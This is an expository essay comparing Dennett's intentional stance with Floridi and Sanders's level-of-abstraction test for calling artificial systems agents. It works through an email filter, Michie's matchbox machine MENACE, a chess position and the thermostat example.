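# Levels of abstraction and the intentional stance: two ways of ascribing agency to artificial systems

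## Two rules for calling a system an agent

An agent, in the broadest sense, is something that acts, rather than something that events merely happen to. Philosophers have never agreed on what more an agent needs, and computer programs made the disagreement harder to ignore, because some respond to their surroundings and change with experience without obviously having minds. Two papers propose general rules. Daniel Dennett's *Intentional Systems* (1971) defines an "intentional system" as anything whose behaviour we can explain and predict, at least sometimes, by ascribing beliefs and desires to it. Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders's *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004) counts a system as an agent if it responds to input, can change without input, and can change the rules by which it changes, all relative to a stated choice of what to observe.

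A program that learns to filter email illustrates both rules. Suppose it sorts each incoming message into its owner's inbox or a junk folder. The owner, who has never seen the code, corrects a mistake by moving the message to the other folder, and the program sorts similar messages differently from then on. It also occasionally clears old newsletters out of the inbox when there has been no new mail or correction.

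To apply Floridi and Sanders's rule, we first list what we will observe. If the list contains the incoming messages, the contents of the two folders and the owner's corrections, the filter is an agent, because it reacts to mail, tidies up unprompted and changes how it sorts when corrected. If we add the code to the list, we see that the corrections alter some stored numbers, which a fixed sorting rule reads. Because the sorting rule is fixed, the filter is no longer adaptable and so no longer an agent. Floridi and Sanders accept this kind of result. They call such a list a level of abstraction, and they hold that whether something is an agent depends on the level at which we describe it.

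Under Dennett's rule, the owner replaces the list with a supposition that the filter wants to keep junk out of the inbox and real mail in it, and that it believes whatever the past messages and corrections would lead a sensible clerk to believe. When a sixth message arrives from a shop whose last five the owner threw away, the owner predicts that it will land in the junk folder, because a rational agent with those beliefs and desires would put it there. If predictions like this come true often enough to be useful, the filter is an intentional system. Lancaster University's *The Intentional Stance*, a teaching page on Dennett, says without qualification that a system is an intentional system if and only if you can predict it this way.

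A system can satisfy one rule and fail the other. A chess program that never learns chooses moves in its thousandth game by the same rules as in its first, so it fails the test of adaptability at any level of abstraction where those fixed rules are observable. But a chess-playing computer was Dennett's main example of an intentional system, and his definition doesn't require learning.

Dennett's essay defines a kind of system but does not define "agent". Reading it as a rule for agency requires the further assumption that a thing acts when it does what its beliefs and desires make reasonable. Most philosophers of action would find that assumption natural.

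### Action and intentional states

Longin (2020), in *Towards a Middle-Ground Theory of Agency for Artificial Intelligence*, describes the American philosopher Donald Davidson's account of action as the standard one. On this account, an event is an action only if somebody does it intentionally and for reasons, and the right beliefs and desires cause it in the right way. Suppose the owner of an email account deletes a message because they want a tidy inbox and believe the message is junk. This desire and belief together cause the keystroke and make sense of it. If a book had fallen on the delete key instead, the message would still have been deleted, but nobody would have acted.

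For an action to be intentional, the belief and desire must cause it "in the right way". An owner might want to delete an angry letter from a relative and be so agitated by the thought that their hand slips onto the key. Their belief and desire caused the deletion, but they did not delete the letter intentionally. Davidson developed this account over several essays, including "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" (1963), "Agency" (1971) and "Intending" (1978). He first held that an intention is just a suitable belief and desire but later, as Longin reports, treated intentions as states in their own right.

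Philosophers use the word "intentional" in two senses, which causes confusion here. In everyday speech, an intentional act is one that somebody means to do. In the philosophy of mind, a state is intentional if it is about something, a wider sense that goes back to Franz Brentano. Beliefs, desires, hopes and fears are all intentional in this sense, and so is an intention to leave the room. Dennett capitalized the word to distinguish Brentano's sense from the everyday one.

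Dennett also offered a working test, which applies to the sentences people use to describe such states. Suppose the owner's landlord writes a newsletter under a false name, and the owner believes that the newsletter's author is a fool. The owner may not believe that the landlord is a fool, even though the author and the landlord are the same person. Swapping one name for the other can therefore make a true report of a belief false, but it cannot do this to a report that the landlord is tall. The object of the state also need not exist, since someone can hope for a letter that nobody has written. Dennett admitted that the approach looked slapdash, but defended it by arguing that people agree about which cases are intentional even when they cannot agree on a formal criterion.

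On the standard account, the email filter acts only if it has beliefs and desires, which requires some of its states to be about something. Some of its stored numbers rise and fall with the behaviour of particular shops and senders, but this doesn't establish that the numbers are about them. Longin distinguishes intentionality that arises within a system from intentionality that people put there or read into it. A map is about a city because people drew it and use it that way, and Longin puts the symbols in a computer program in the same category. Davidson's account requires intentionality that arises within the system. Longin concluded in 2020 that no existing program had it, whether the program used hand-written rules, rules learned from data, or both.

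The argument is much more convincing for hand-written programs than for systems that learn. If an engineer writes "junk anything that mentions a lottery", whatever meaning the rule has plainly comes from the engineer. But nobody wrote the rule by which a learning filter treats the sixth message from the shop. Developers supplied a learning procedure, the owner supplied corrections, and the filter's sorting resulted from both. Longin grants that learning systems develop their own internal representations but still excludes them, on the grounds that the property they lack is in neither the hardware nor the software. On that criterion, it is hard to see what observation of the filter could settle the question.

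A looser account has the opposite problem of admitting too many systems. Barandiaran and colleagues, whose theory of minimal agency Longin discusses, require only that a system be distinct from its environment, actively regulate its exchanges with that environment, and do so according to some norm or goal of its own. A single living cell qualifies. They doubted that artificial systems would qualify, but Longin argues that all of them do, since every program has boundaries, uses resources to produce its outputs and pursues some goal, even if only to reduce errors. As a result, neither this theory nor the strict one, which admits no programs, distinguishes the learning filter from a fixed list of banned words. Longin proposes a scale with intermediate kinds of agency. Dennett, like Floridi and Sanders, had already taken a different approach, making agency depend on how somebody predicts or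 describes the system.

### From chess computers to computer ethics

Dennett's essay appeared in the *Journal of Philosophy* on 25 February 1971, the same year as Davidson's "Agency". It addressed a dispute over whether psychology should refer to beliefs and desires. The behaviourist B. F. Skinner and the philosopher W. V. Quine wanted a science of behaviour that did not. Dennett thought that such talk was indispensable for prediction but explained nothing about intelligence, because anyone who uses it takes the system's rationality for granted. Dennett compares this assumption to a loan. A theorist may describe a part of the brain as reading a message, but must later repay the loan by describing a mechanism that does the reading without itself being an intelligent reader.

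Dennett used the chess computer as an example because it clearly showed the value of borrowing intentional terms. The best machines of the day were too complex for even their designers to predict from the program, and an opponent did better by asking what move would be most rational. Dennett declined to pursue whether the machine really believed anything. The predicted move is the same whether one speaks of beliefs, "belief-analogues" or "Intentional whatnots". Philosophie.ch's bibliography, *Daniel C. Dennett*, lists reprints of the essay in 1978 and 1981. The book that gave the method its familiar name, *The Intentional Stance*, followed in 1987.

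Dennett remarked in 1971 that it is much easier to decide whether a machine can be an intentional system than whether it can be conscious or morally responsible. He left the moral questions to a separate paper, "Mechanism and Responsibility" (1973).

Floridi and Sanders approached agency through computer ethics, the branch of applied ethics that deals with the design and use of computers. Much of that field concerned misplaced blame. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* explains, large teams write software, reuse one another's code and hand the result to users they never meet, so the person who made the mistake is rarely the person whose action did the damage. The computer is closest to the harm, so people blame it, and they do so more readily because they attribute intentions to it, especially when designers have made it behave like a human partner.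 Friedman and Kahn, two researchers in the field, therefore recommended designs that make the computer look less like an agent. This literature treats attributing intentions to a computer as a hazard, whereas Dennett had offered it as a good way to beat a chess machine.

One of Floridi and Sanders's early cases was an email filter. In *Webbot*, Floridi and Sanders (1999) call a filter "faulty (evil)" if it passes on a message that it should stop, or stops one that it should pass on. They measure the fault by counting the misplaced messages, so a filter that lets through three advertisements and blocks two genuine letters scores five. Any action that raises the score is evil. They also give a finer ordering, which ranks one state of the filter as worse than another only if it contains all the same errors and more. By the simple count, letting through five advertisements is worse than losing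 one letter from a hospital. By the finer ordering, the two cannot be ranked, because neither set of errors contains the other. Both measures presuppose that somebody has already decided which messages should get through.

A broken filter, or one that never learned anything, could make these errors. In their 2004 paper, published that August in *Minds and Machines*, Floridi and Sanders asked what sort of thing can perform such actions. They proposed to accept that computers can be agents but to separate agency from blame, whereas Friedman and Kahn wanted to remove the appearance of agency from computers. Floridi and Sanders argue that there is room for a concept of moral agent that does not require free will, mental states or responsibility, and they call the result "mind-less morality". The only work by Dennett in their reference list is his 1997 essay "When HAL Kills, Who's to Blame?",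 about the computer in the film *2001*. They cite him on blame but not on his theory of intentional systems, which was then thirty-three years old.

Both proposals leave open whether a machine has a mind. Dennett describes the machine in terms of beliefs and desires but declines to ask whether the beliefs are real. Floridi and Sanders instead describe it in terms of states, inputs and rules.

### Realism, evidence and moral agency

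How much this difference matters depends on three questions. The first, about realism, is whether agency ascribed under a rule belongs to the system or only to somebody's way of looking at it. The filter is an agent under the owner's list of observables but not under the programmer's. Dennett says that a thing is an intentional system only in relation to somebody who is trying to predict or explain what it does. People can still be wrong about some facts that depend on a point of view. Whether a town lies to the north depends on where one stands, but a traveller who gets it wrong will get lost. Other such facts, like whether a cloud resembles a camel, seem to be mostly about the onlooker. Agency under either rule could be of either kind, and the answer may differ between the rules.

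The two rules also differ in the evidence they require. Suppose an observer has a month's record of the filter's mail. For Floridi and Sanders, the relevant entries are those in which the filter treats the same sort of message differently before and after a correction, since these suggest that its rule has changed. For Dennett, the relevant evidence is how often an observer who assumed the filter was rational would have predicted its behaviour correctly. But a fixed rule with a hidden memory could produce the same record as a changing rule, and predicting that the filter will do what it did last time might be right just as often as ascribing beliefs to it. The philosopher Stephen Stich, quoted by Lancaster University, describes Dennett's condition as being able to "usefully predict" behaviour by assuming rationality, which doesn't specify what the predictions have to be more useful than.

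A further question is what makes an artificial agent a *moral* agent. Suppose the filter junks a letter from a hospital and the owner misses an operation. Floridi and Sanders would distinguish moral accountability, or being the source of a good or evil action, from moral responsibility, which also requires being a proper object of praise or blame for it. (Others in computer ethics use "accountability" for something that people owe one another.) Brey (2014) points out that philosophers have traditionally counted only human beings as moral agents, and expects even advanced robots that can deliberate about morality to fall short of full moral agency. The two sides disagree about whether something can be a moral agent if one can trace a harm to it but cannot sensibly blame it, though neither proposes to blame the filter. Dennett's rule complicates the dispute because it lets one ascribe to the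 filter the beliefs and desires that critics of its moral agency say it lacks.

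## Finding an agent at a level of abstraction

In Floridi and Sanders's procedure, an observer first lists the variables to record, then describes the system as a set of states with rules for moving between them, and finally checks that description for interactivity, autonomy and adaptability. The list of variables deserves the most attention because whether the email filter counted as an agent depended on it.

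### Observables, states and rules

Floridi and Sanders (2004), in *Levellism and the Method of Abstraction*, start from a variable with a fixed set of possible values. It becomes an observable once somebody states which feature of the system it represents. Suppose researchers in Oxford and Rome both use a variable *h*, with rational values, for a person's height. If one measures in feet and the other in metres, they share a variable but not an observable, since *h* takes different values for the same person. The set of values also has to suit the system. Red, amber and green are enough for a traffic light in Rome, but lights in Oxford also show red and amber together for part of the cycle, so an observer there needs a fourth value.

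A level of abstraction is a finite, non-empty set of observables. A wine buyer's level might include maker, vintage and price, while a taster's would include colour, acidity and sweetness. Floridi, in *Levels of Abstraction and the Turing Test*, describes choosing a level as deciding what will be observable, and therefore knowable, rather than ignoring details already known. Several levels can be linked in a gradient of abstractions, but finding an agent requires only one.

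Ignoring some details of an orderly system can make it look random. Floridi and Sanders imagine watching a game of chess but seeing only which column each piece is in, where the columns run from one player to the other. A rook moving up its column seems to stand still, and whether a move captures anything seems to be a matter of chance. The players are following the usual rules, and the game looks random only because the observer can't see the rows.

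Once the observer has a list of observables, their values at a given moment make up the system's state. A transition is a change from one state to another. *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* calls a transition external if it takes input or produces output, and internal otherwise. Which kind it is also depends on the list. If we record a car's speed but not the position of its accelerator, an increase to sixty miles an hour counts as internal. If we add the accelerator's position to the list, the same increase counts as external because it is a response to input.

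The three criteria apply to this description. A system is interactive if it and its environment can act on each other, autonomous if it can make internal transitions, and adaptable if its interactions can change the rules that govern its transitions. Floridi and Sanders reached these criteria by rejecting a simpler test, which counted anything that initiates a change or exerts power on its surroundings as an agent, because it would include earthquakes. They then classified familiar things by what a video camera might record over thirty seconds. A rock meets none of the criteria, a postbox is only interactive, and a pendulum is only autonomous. A thermostat is interactive and adaptable but not autonomous, and a human being meets all three criteria. A much longer recording would show the rock eroding, which would make it interactive.

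Some of their other examples apply the idea of adaptability loosely. In their paper on the method, Floridi and Sanders say that a pendulum becomes adaptable if we take air resistance into account, and interactive if we also record the whistling sound it makes. If it is still autonomous, it is now an agent, although they don't draw that conclusion and elsewhere hold that most things are not agents at any level. *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* gives the example of SmartPaint, a coating whose electrical properties change when vibrations threaten to crack a structure. The paint becomes an agent once the observer records the vibrations as well as the electrical properties. But a pendulum slowed by air obeys the same law of motion the whole time, and the paint need not learn anything. Something changes in response to the surroundings in both cases, but it is not obvious that a rule changes.

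### MENACE at three levels

Floridi and Sanders's most detailed example is a machine that learns. MENACE, the Matchbox Educable Noughts and Crosses Engine, plays noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe). Its inventor, the British computer scientist Donald Michie, built it from matchboxes and coloured beads. Michie (1963) explains in *Experiments on the mechanization of game-learning* that the machine always plays first and has 287 boxes, one for each position it can face, counting rotated and reflected boards as the same. Each colour of bead stands for a move. To find the machine's move, a person takes the box for the current position, shakes it and tilts it forward. The first bead to reach a V-shaped partition at the front decides the move.

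After the game, the person adjusts every box that the machine used. If the machine lost, they leave out the bead that decided that box's move. If it drew, they put the bead back with one more of the same colour, and if it won, with three more.

MENACE can open in a corner, the middle of a side, or the centre. The opening box starts with four beads for each, so the chance of a corner is 4 in 12. If the machine opens in a corner and loses, three of the remaining eleven beads are for corners. Boxes for later moves start with fewer beads, going down to one of each colour for the machine's fourth move, so a single result changes their odds more. Michie designed them this way because a late move is more likely than an early one to have decided the outcome. The table gives the chance that MENACE will repeat the move it has just played when the same position next comes up.

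| Result of the game | Opening move (starts with four beads for each of three moves) | Fourth move (starts with one bead for each of three moves) |
|---|---|---|
| Before any game | 4/12 (33%) | 1/3 (33%) |
| Loss | 3/11 (27%) | 0/2 (0%) |
| Draw | 5/13 (38%) | 2/4 (50%) |
| Win | 7/15 (47%) | 4/6 (67%) |

One loss can thus eliminate a fourth move for good, but eliminating a new opening would take four losses in a row.

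*On the Morality of Artificial Agents* examines MENACE at three levels of abstraction. At the level of a single game, we record the board after each turn and the final result. MENACE is interactive, since it takes the opponent's moves as input and outputs its own. Floridi and Sanders also count it as autonomous, because what we can observe doesn't determine which legal move it will choose. But it isn't adaptable, because we can't observe a change in how it chooses moves from one game alone.

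Their case for autonomy is weaker than it looks, because they define autonomy as changing state without input, and a reply to an opponent's move is a response to input even if chance helps to decide it. The opening move fits the definition better, as the opponent has not yet moved. But somebody has to shake the box, so the matchbox machine acts unprompted only if we count that person as part of it. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue that agency in general depends on where we draw this kind of boundary. The difficulty is smaller for Michie's Pegasus 2 computer version of MENACE, which played both sides at about a game a second without anybody handling beads.

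At the level of a tournament, we record many games and can see whether the results change over time. In Michie's computer runs, the opening player had an advantage of about two to one when both sides played at random. A player with a fixed random rule should stay near that ratio, so a steady improvement against an unchanging opponent would indicate that the rule is changing. MENACE is therefore adaptable at this level, as well as interactive and autonomous, so it is an agent.

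Floridi and Sanders add that after enough games MENACE cannot lose. But Michie ran a computer version twice against a random opponent, and it did not become infallible in either run. He thought the rewards and penalties were too strong, so the program settled on some choices too early and never fully corrected them. MENACE still meets the condition of adaptability, which requires its rule to change but not to improve.

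At the system level, we also see the boxes and the written instructions for using them. We can now see that only the number of beads changes, not the rule, because the instructions in every game are to draw a bead at random and then add or remove beads according to the result. According to Floridi and Sanders, MENACE is still interactive and autonomous at this level, but it is no longer adaptable and so no longer an agent. They say the same of machine learning in general, and argue that a level which hides the code suits most modern software, because its users cannot read the code.

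### When the rules are part of the state

Floridi and Sanders's judgment about the open boxes conflicts with a remark in the same paper. In defining adaptability, they note that it may follow from the other two criteria if a system's internal state contains its transition rules and the observer can see that state, presumably because a system that can change its state can then change its rules. MENACE with its boxes open seems to be such a system, since the beads are visible and fix the chance of each move. Yet Floridi and Sanders also hold that a program is not adaptable if we can see that its transition rule is a consequence of its state.

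The word "may" prevents an outright contradiction, because it allows for systems that are not adaptable even though their visible state contains their rules. To reconcile the two passages, though, we need some difference between MENACE and the systems the remark is about.

It would be strange if replacing MENACE's beads with written rules made the machine adaptable. Yet it would, if what matters is that beads are only quantities that a rule uses, while an adaptable system's state contains actual instructions. Suppose we replace the beads in the opening box with a card that reads "play a corner with a chance of 4 in 12", and the operator changes this to "3 in 11" after a loss. The card is a visible rule that experience changes. But with a card in every box, the machine would play exactly as MENACE does, and the operator would be rewriting the cards according to instructions that never change.

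Adding another layer of learning does not help either. Michie revised the computer program so that it compared each result with the average of past results. A draw counted in the machine's favour if it had usually been losing, and against it if it had usually been winning. Experience now changed how the program learned, but a fixed formula still determined the change.

The difference could instead lie in what the observer sees. An observer who could see the beads but not the instructions would watch the chances change from game to game without seeing a fixed rule behind them, and the remark about stored rules could apply at this intermediate level. This reading is consistent, but it fits poorly with Floridi and Sanders's explanation of the MENACE case, which relies largely on the beads. They argue that once the beads are part of the observable state, the rule is merely a response to input.

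The underlying problem is that we can describe the same behaviour either as following one rule or as changing between several. Abel, Precup and colleagues (2023), in *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning*, show this formally for programs that learn from rewards. They define an agent as a single function that takes the whole history of its actions and observations and gives the probability of each possible next action. By this definition, MENACE has one rule that never changes. We can even write down the part that governs its opening. If corner openings have so far produced *W* wins, *D* draws and *L* losses, and all openings together have produced *W′*, *D′* and *L′*, then the chance that MENACE opens in a corner is

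(4 + 3*W* + *D* − *L*) / (12 + 3*W′* + *D′* − *L′*).

Somebody who watches the tournament can get all these numbers without opening a box. So even at the tournament level, MENACE follows a fixed rule, if the rule can refer to past games.

The opposite description is also always available. Abel and colleagues prove that any agent in any environment behaves exactly as if it were switching among a set of other agents in response to experience, and that there are infinitely many such sets. For MENACE, a natural set consists of players whose chances of making each move in each position never change. After each game, MENACE switches from one of these players to another. But the theorem also applies to a chess program that never learns, which we can describe as switching among very simple players, each of which always makes the same move. Unless we restrict which sets we can use, every agent will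 count as learning.

To apply the test of adaptability, we therefore need to decide what counts as a single rule, as well as what to observe. One option is to let a rule depend only on the current visible state. If the state at the tournament level is just the board, MENACE's rule changes from game to game. When we can see inside the boxes, the state also includes the beads, and the rule is fixed. This option gives Floridi and Sanders's verdicts at all three levels, but it makes their remark about stored rules false, because a change in anything visible would be a change of state and never of rule.

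Alternatively, the observer could treat part of the visible state, such as the beads, as the system's rules. The remark is then true, but MENACE remains adaptable with its boxes open, and reading a program's code no longer stops it from being an agent. So the two passages are both correct only if we switch conventions between them. It seems better to give up the remark than the example, since the remark is a single sentence and the example supports the claim that agency depends on the level of abstraction.

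Abel and colleagues (2025) make this decision part of what they call a reference frame. A frame specifies which changes in behaviour count as adaptation, along with the system's boundary, the variables used to decide whether it causes its own actions, and a principle for deciding whether it has a goal. Their argument is informal, and they leave a precise definition of a frame to later work. They also use "adaptivity" more broadly than Floridi and Sanders use "adaptability", since on some frames any change of output in response to input is enough. Still, MENACE supports their view that deciding whether a system is an agent requires more than a list of variables.

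### Leaving out goals and beliefs

The observables in the MENACE example include boards, results, beads and instructions, but no goals or beliefs. Floridi and Sanders defend these omissions against critics who think a moral agent must have both.

They concede that an observer could easily add goal-directed behaviour to the list, but they see little point in it because both human beings and artificial agents would satisfy the extra condition. They also think a description without goals is better suited to groups and institutions, where good or harm may result from many agents acting together.

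Adding goals may be harder than they suggest. As Abel and colleagues point out, we can describe any system that produces outputs as if it had a goal. For example, we could say that a broken thermostat that always sets the temperature to 20 degrees has the goal of doing so. We could likewise describe MENACE as wanting to win, to avoid losing, or to collect beads. To record its goal as an observable, we would first need a principle for choosing among these descriptions.

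Floridi and Sanders exclude beliefs, desires and other intentional states for a different reason. They argue that requiring such states presupposes privileged access to the agent's mind, either from a God's-eye view or through something like introspection. They accept that this access is possible in theory but doubt that anyone can guarantee it in practice. They state the level of abstraction to keep the analysis to what is observable and exclude psychological speculation. They apply the same restriction to people, and consider what an agent intended only when they ask whether it is morally responsible.

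But Floridi and Sanders's definition of an observable does not require them to exclude beliefs. They say that an observable need not come from measurement or even perception, and that it may represent something constructed purely for the analysis. We could therefore add a yes-or-no variable for whether MENACE believes that a corner is a good opening, but it would be hard to decide which value to record. Opening the box and finding seven corner beads out of fifteen would not settle it, because we would first have to decide how many corner beads count as a belief.

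We could instead set the value by observing how MENACE plays, which would require no privileged access. Floridi and Sanders might object that a belief inferred from past moves adds nothing to the record of those moves, but it would add something if it helped us predict the next move. Dennett made successful prediction the test for ascribing beliefs.

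## Finding an agent by ascribing beliefs and desires

If successful prediction is the test, we look for the set of beliefs and desires that best predicts how MENACE plays. If that set includes the belief that a corner is a good opening, then MENACE believes it, and we don't have to decide how many corner beads amount to a belief. In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) holds that there is nothing more to believing something than being predictable in this way. In 1971 he had required only that beliefs and desires predict an intentional system's behaviour some of the time, but by 1981 he required them to predict a great deal of it reliably. An untrained MENACE would fail this higher standard because it picks its moves at random, regardless of what would be rational.

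### What a system ought to believe and want

An intentional prediction takes four steps. We decide to treat the system as a rational agent. We work out which beliefs it ought to have, given its situation and purpose, and then do the same for its desires. Finally, we predict that it will do whatever would further those desires if those beliefs were true. Suppose a mouse can see a cat at the hole on its left and cheese at the hole on its right. In his 1971 essay, Dennett pointed out that we all know which way the mouse will go, even if we know nothing about its training or experiments with mazes.

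The rule for beliefs is to ascribe every truth relevant to the system's interests that its experience has made available. People in a lecture room could easily work out the ratio of spectacle-wearers to trouser-wearers, but we don't ascribe a belief about it to them because they have no reason to care. The rule ascribes slightly too many beliefs, since people forget things. It also never yields a false belief, so Dennett requires a special explanation for each one and expects that explanation to consist mostly of true beliefs. A drinker who mistakenly believes there is a snake on the next barstool may still be right that he is in a bar, that the stool is a yard away, and that he seems to see a snake on it.

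We first ascribe basic desires, such as those for survival, food, comfort and the absence of pain, and then desires for whatever the system believes will help it satisfy them. For a chess computer, the aims of the game replace biological needs. Very specific desires usually depend on language. Dennett's example is a wish for a two-egg mushroom omelette and half a bottle of lightly chilled white Burgundy, which we could hardly ascribe to a creature that couldn't order them.

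We have to work out beliefs and desires together, which threatens to make the procedure circular. A man standing under a tree gives us evidence that he believes it is raining only if he wants to stay dry, and evidence that he wants to stay dry only if he believes the tree will shelter him. Dennett accepts that no single action can break this circle. He breaks it with the general presumption that creatures believe and want what they ought to in their circumstances. For animals, he rests this presumption on natural selection, which tends to remove creatures whose responses don't suit their surroundings.

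Much depends here on the word "ought", and Dennett has no complete theory of what it requires. Stich (2011), in *Dennett on Intentional Systems*, a reprint of a 1981 paper, explains that Dennett expected a new discipline to supply one, drawing on logic, decision theory and game theory. Until then, people making predictions have to rely on common sense. Dennett called the discipline "intentional-system theory" and later titled a handbook chapter *Intentional Systems Theory* (2007).

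### One chess position, three stances

Dennett calls this method the intentional stance and contrasts it with two others. From the physical stance, we predict what a thing will do from its physical make-up and the laws of nature, as when a cook predicts what will happen to a pot left too long on the burner. From the design stance, we ignore the physical details and assume that the thing has a certain design and will work as designed. For example, we can tell when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery.

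A chess position shows how the three differ. Suppose a computer is playing Black and has the next move. Its king is on g8, behind pawns on f7, g7 and h7, and its only other piece is a rook on d8. White has a king on g1, pawns on f2, g2 and h2, a rook on e1, and an unprotected knight on d4. The computer's rook can take the knight, but that would leave the back row unguarded. White's rook could then move to e8 and give checkmate, because the computer's own pawns block its king's escape.

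Suppose also that the computer runs a crude program. It tries each legal move, adds up the points for the pieces each side would then have (five for a rook, three for a knight, one for a pawn), and plays the move that gives it the best balance. It never considers White's reply.

| Stance | What the predictor needs to know | What it predicts | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical | The state of every circuit, the signal produced by White's last move, and the laws of physics | The exact marks that the computer will print | More calculation than any person could do |
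| Design | The program | The rook takes the knight | Access to the program, and the time to work through it by hand |
| Intentional | The rules and aim of chess, the position, and what information the computer has | The rook leaves the knight alone, and the computer probably plays one of six other moves | A minute's thought by a decent player |

The design stance predicts the capture because the computer is three points behind, taking the knight would bring it level, and no other move changes the balance. Somebody using the intentional stance assumes instead that the computer wants to win and can see the checkmate. Of its seventeen legal moves, six make it safe to take the knight next turn without an immediate loss. Five are pawn moves that open an escape square for the king, and the other moves the king to f8, where it guards e8. The opponent has no strong reason to expect one of these over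 another. Dennett thinks that in most positions, too, perhaps half a dozen moves have any merit, so the intentional stance greatly narrows the possibilities even when it can't identify a single move.

Here the intentional prediction is wrong and the design prediction is right. Dennett acknowledged this risk in 1971. Predictions from the design stance depend on the machine not breaking down, and predictions from the intentional stance also depend on its being well designed. The intentional stance does better against the strong programs Dennett had in mind.

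We can change stances whenever our purposes change. In Dennett's example, the computer's opponent takes the intentional stance, somebody redesigning it takes the design stance, and somebody repairing it takes the physical stance. We also have to change stances when a prediction's assumptions fail. If somebody pumps an alarm clock full of liquid helium, we can't predict what it will do from how it is meant to work, so we return to the physical stance.

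*The Design Stance and Its Artefacts* (2020) argues that the stances do not form a ladder with design in the middle, because Dennett's design stance is really two stances. In one, we treat an artefact as the product of a designer with intentions. In the other, we treat it as having a purpose without referring to a designer. The distinction matters for the crude program, whose programmer presumably intended it to avoid checkmate. A prediction based on that intention would be wrong, while one based on the program's instructions would be right. Anybody who works out what the programmer intended is also already taking the intentional stance towards the programmer.

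### The thermostat

Dennett requires an ascription of beliefs and desires to give us predictive power that we lacked. Without this requirement, almost anything might seem to qualify as an agent. He imagines a lectern that believes it is at the centre of the civilized world and wants above all to stay there. A rational agent with that belief and desire would keep still, and so does the lectern. Dennett rules it out because we already knew it would do nothing, and we chose its belief and desire to fit.

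A thermostat barely qualifies. Dennett is willing to grant it about half a dozen beliefs, for example that the room is too cold or that the boiler is on. But he adds that this is too generous, because a thermostat has no concept of a room or a boiler. Connected to different equipment, the same device could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train. We can say only that it believes something is too much one way or the other, and that it acts to correct it.

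Dennett then improves the device step by step. He gives it an eye that can recognize shivering people, an ear so that people can tell it how cold they are, and enough geography to conclude that it is probably somewhere cold if it learns that it is in Winnipeg in December. It also begins to choose and buy its own fuel. With each addition, the device could do fewer other jobs without being rebuilt, and it becomes more reasonable to say that its beliefs are about heat and about this particular room. Dennett sees no point in the series where real belief begins, and he puts human beings at its far end.

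The computer scientist John McCarthy (1979), in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, used the same example and considered Dennett's reasons for ascribing beliefs to machines very similar to his own. Unlike Dennett, however, he distinguished when such an ascription is legitimate from when it is useful. Ascribing a belief to a machine is legitimate when it expresses the same information about the machine as it would about a person, and useful when it helps us understand the machine's structure, its past or future behaviour, or how to repair or improve it.

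McCarthy's thermostat has three possible beliefs (that the room is too cold, too hot, or all right) and one goal, that the room should be all right. These ascriptions are legitimate but hardly useful, since anybody can understand a thermostat without them. Ascribing beliefs and goals is much more useful for a complicated program, even for somebody who has its full code, because the program's current state may be impossible to observe directly and simulating the program could be a billion times too slow.

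McCarthy ascribes beliefs to machines to help repair them as well as to predict their behaviour. When it was too hot upstairs in his house, he asked whether the upstairs thermostat mistakenly believed that it was too cold there, or whether the furnace's thermostat was mistaken about the water. Neither was mistaken; a valve was stuck. McCarthy would even say that a thermostat whose wires to the furnace have been cut still knows whether the room is too cold, because saying so might help somebody fix it. We can no longer predict from its beliefs whether the heating will come on, but we can tell from them that the fault lies elsewhere.

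Both authors expected resistance to the thermostat example, and McCarthy admitted to using it partly as a provocation. *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, by the philosopher Jonathan Bennett, proposes a "unity condition" that would exclude it. An animal looks for food in many ways, in response to many sights and smells, and no single chemical explanation covers all of this behaviour and nothing else. Saying that the animal wants food unifies behaviour that would otherwise need several chemical explanations. Ascribing beliefs to a thermostat unifies nothing in this way, because one simple mechanism already explains everything it does.

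McCarthy's paper gives a partial answer. Thermostats measure temperature in many different ways, so across all possible thermostats, their beliefs are more alike than their mechanisms. This is a good reason to describe thermostats in general by what they "believe". But Bennett's condition concerns the behaviour of individuals, and the reason is weaker for a particular thermostat, which has only one mechanism.

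### Agents that reason badly

People blunder, as the crude chess program did. In *Could Man Be an Irrational Animal?*, Stich points to a growing body of psychology experiments in which people reasoned badly. If an intentional system has to be rational, these people seem to have no beliefs, at least while they are making their mistakes. That would be absurd, because we often explain a mistake by saying what the person believed.

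Dennett can easily accommodate many mistakes because they aren't irrational. Suppose we train somebody to press a button under the longer of two lines, and then show them the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which arrowheads make lines of the same length look unequal. They will press the button under the line that looks longer. Dennett observes that we can predict this error from the intentional stance, because a rational agent who falsely believed that line was longer would make it too.

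Errors of reasoning are harder to explain. Dennett advises starting with the assumption of perfect rationality and lowering the estimate as failures accumulate. When a prediction fails, we first suspect that the agent lacked some information or wanted something else, and we question its rationality only as a last resort. We could keep treating the crude program as rational by saying that it captured on d4 because it did not know that White would reply. But that ignorance would be inexplicable, because the program has the rules of chess, including the rule that players take turns, and we are supposed to ascribe the beliefs that a system ought to have.

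As we make more of these exceptions, we can rely less on a system's beliefs, desires and actions fitting together. Dennett says that eventually we are just predicting from observed patterns of response, which amounts to taking the design stance. He thinks an asylum attendant does this when managing a patient who always does the opposite of what anybody suggests.

Dennett uses another example from chess to reject the alternative of building a fixed allowance for error into the theory of belief. Suppose a large population of poor players makes an average of three illegal moves per game, and nobody notices. They are still playing chess and breaking its rules, not playing a different game whose rules permit three illegal moves. Similarly, people sometimes refuse to accept what follows from their own beliefs, but they can't defend this by appealing to a rule that permits it.

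The analogy shows that a standard can apply to people who often fall short of it. But the intentional stance is supposed to be a method of prediction, and to predict how these games will go, we need to know which illegal moves the players tend to make, which we can't learn from their shared standard. An example of Dennett's that Stich discusses has the same limitation. Dennett imagines two robots, Ruth and Sally, that both act like a woman called Mary. Ruth works the same way inside as Mary, but Sally reaches the same results by a different method, so Sally's delays and errors may not match Mary's. Ascribing Mary's beliefs to the robots is supposed to predict the actions of both equally well, but it can do so only if those actions are described in a way that leaves out the errors.

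Stich thinks that much of Dennett's theory is close to the truth and that its mistake is an "infatuation with idealized rationality". He would keep the beliefs and desires but drop the requirement that they be the ones a rational agent would have. We could then say that somebody reasoned badly from a belief without switching to another stance. But we would lose Dennett's method for working out what a system believes before seeing what it does, and would need another. The assumption of rationality is hard to do without in the example of the mouse, the cat and the cheese. It is much less helpful for a person taking a reasoning test, where the interesting answers are the ones that aren't rational.

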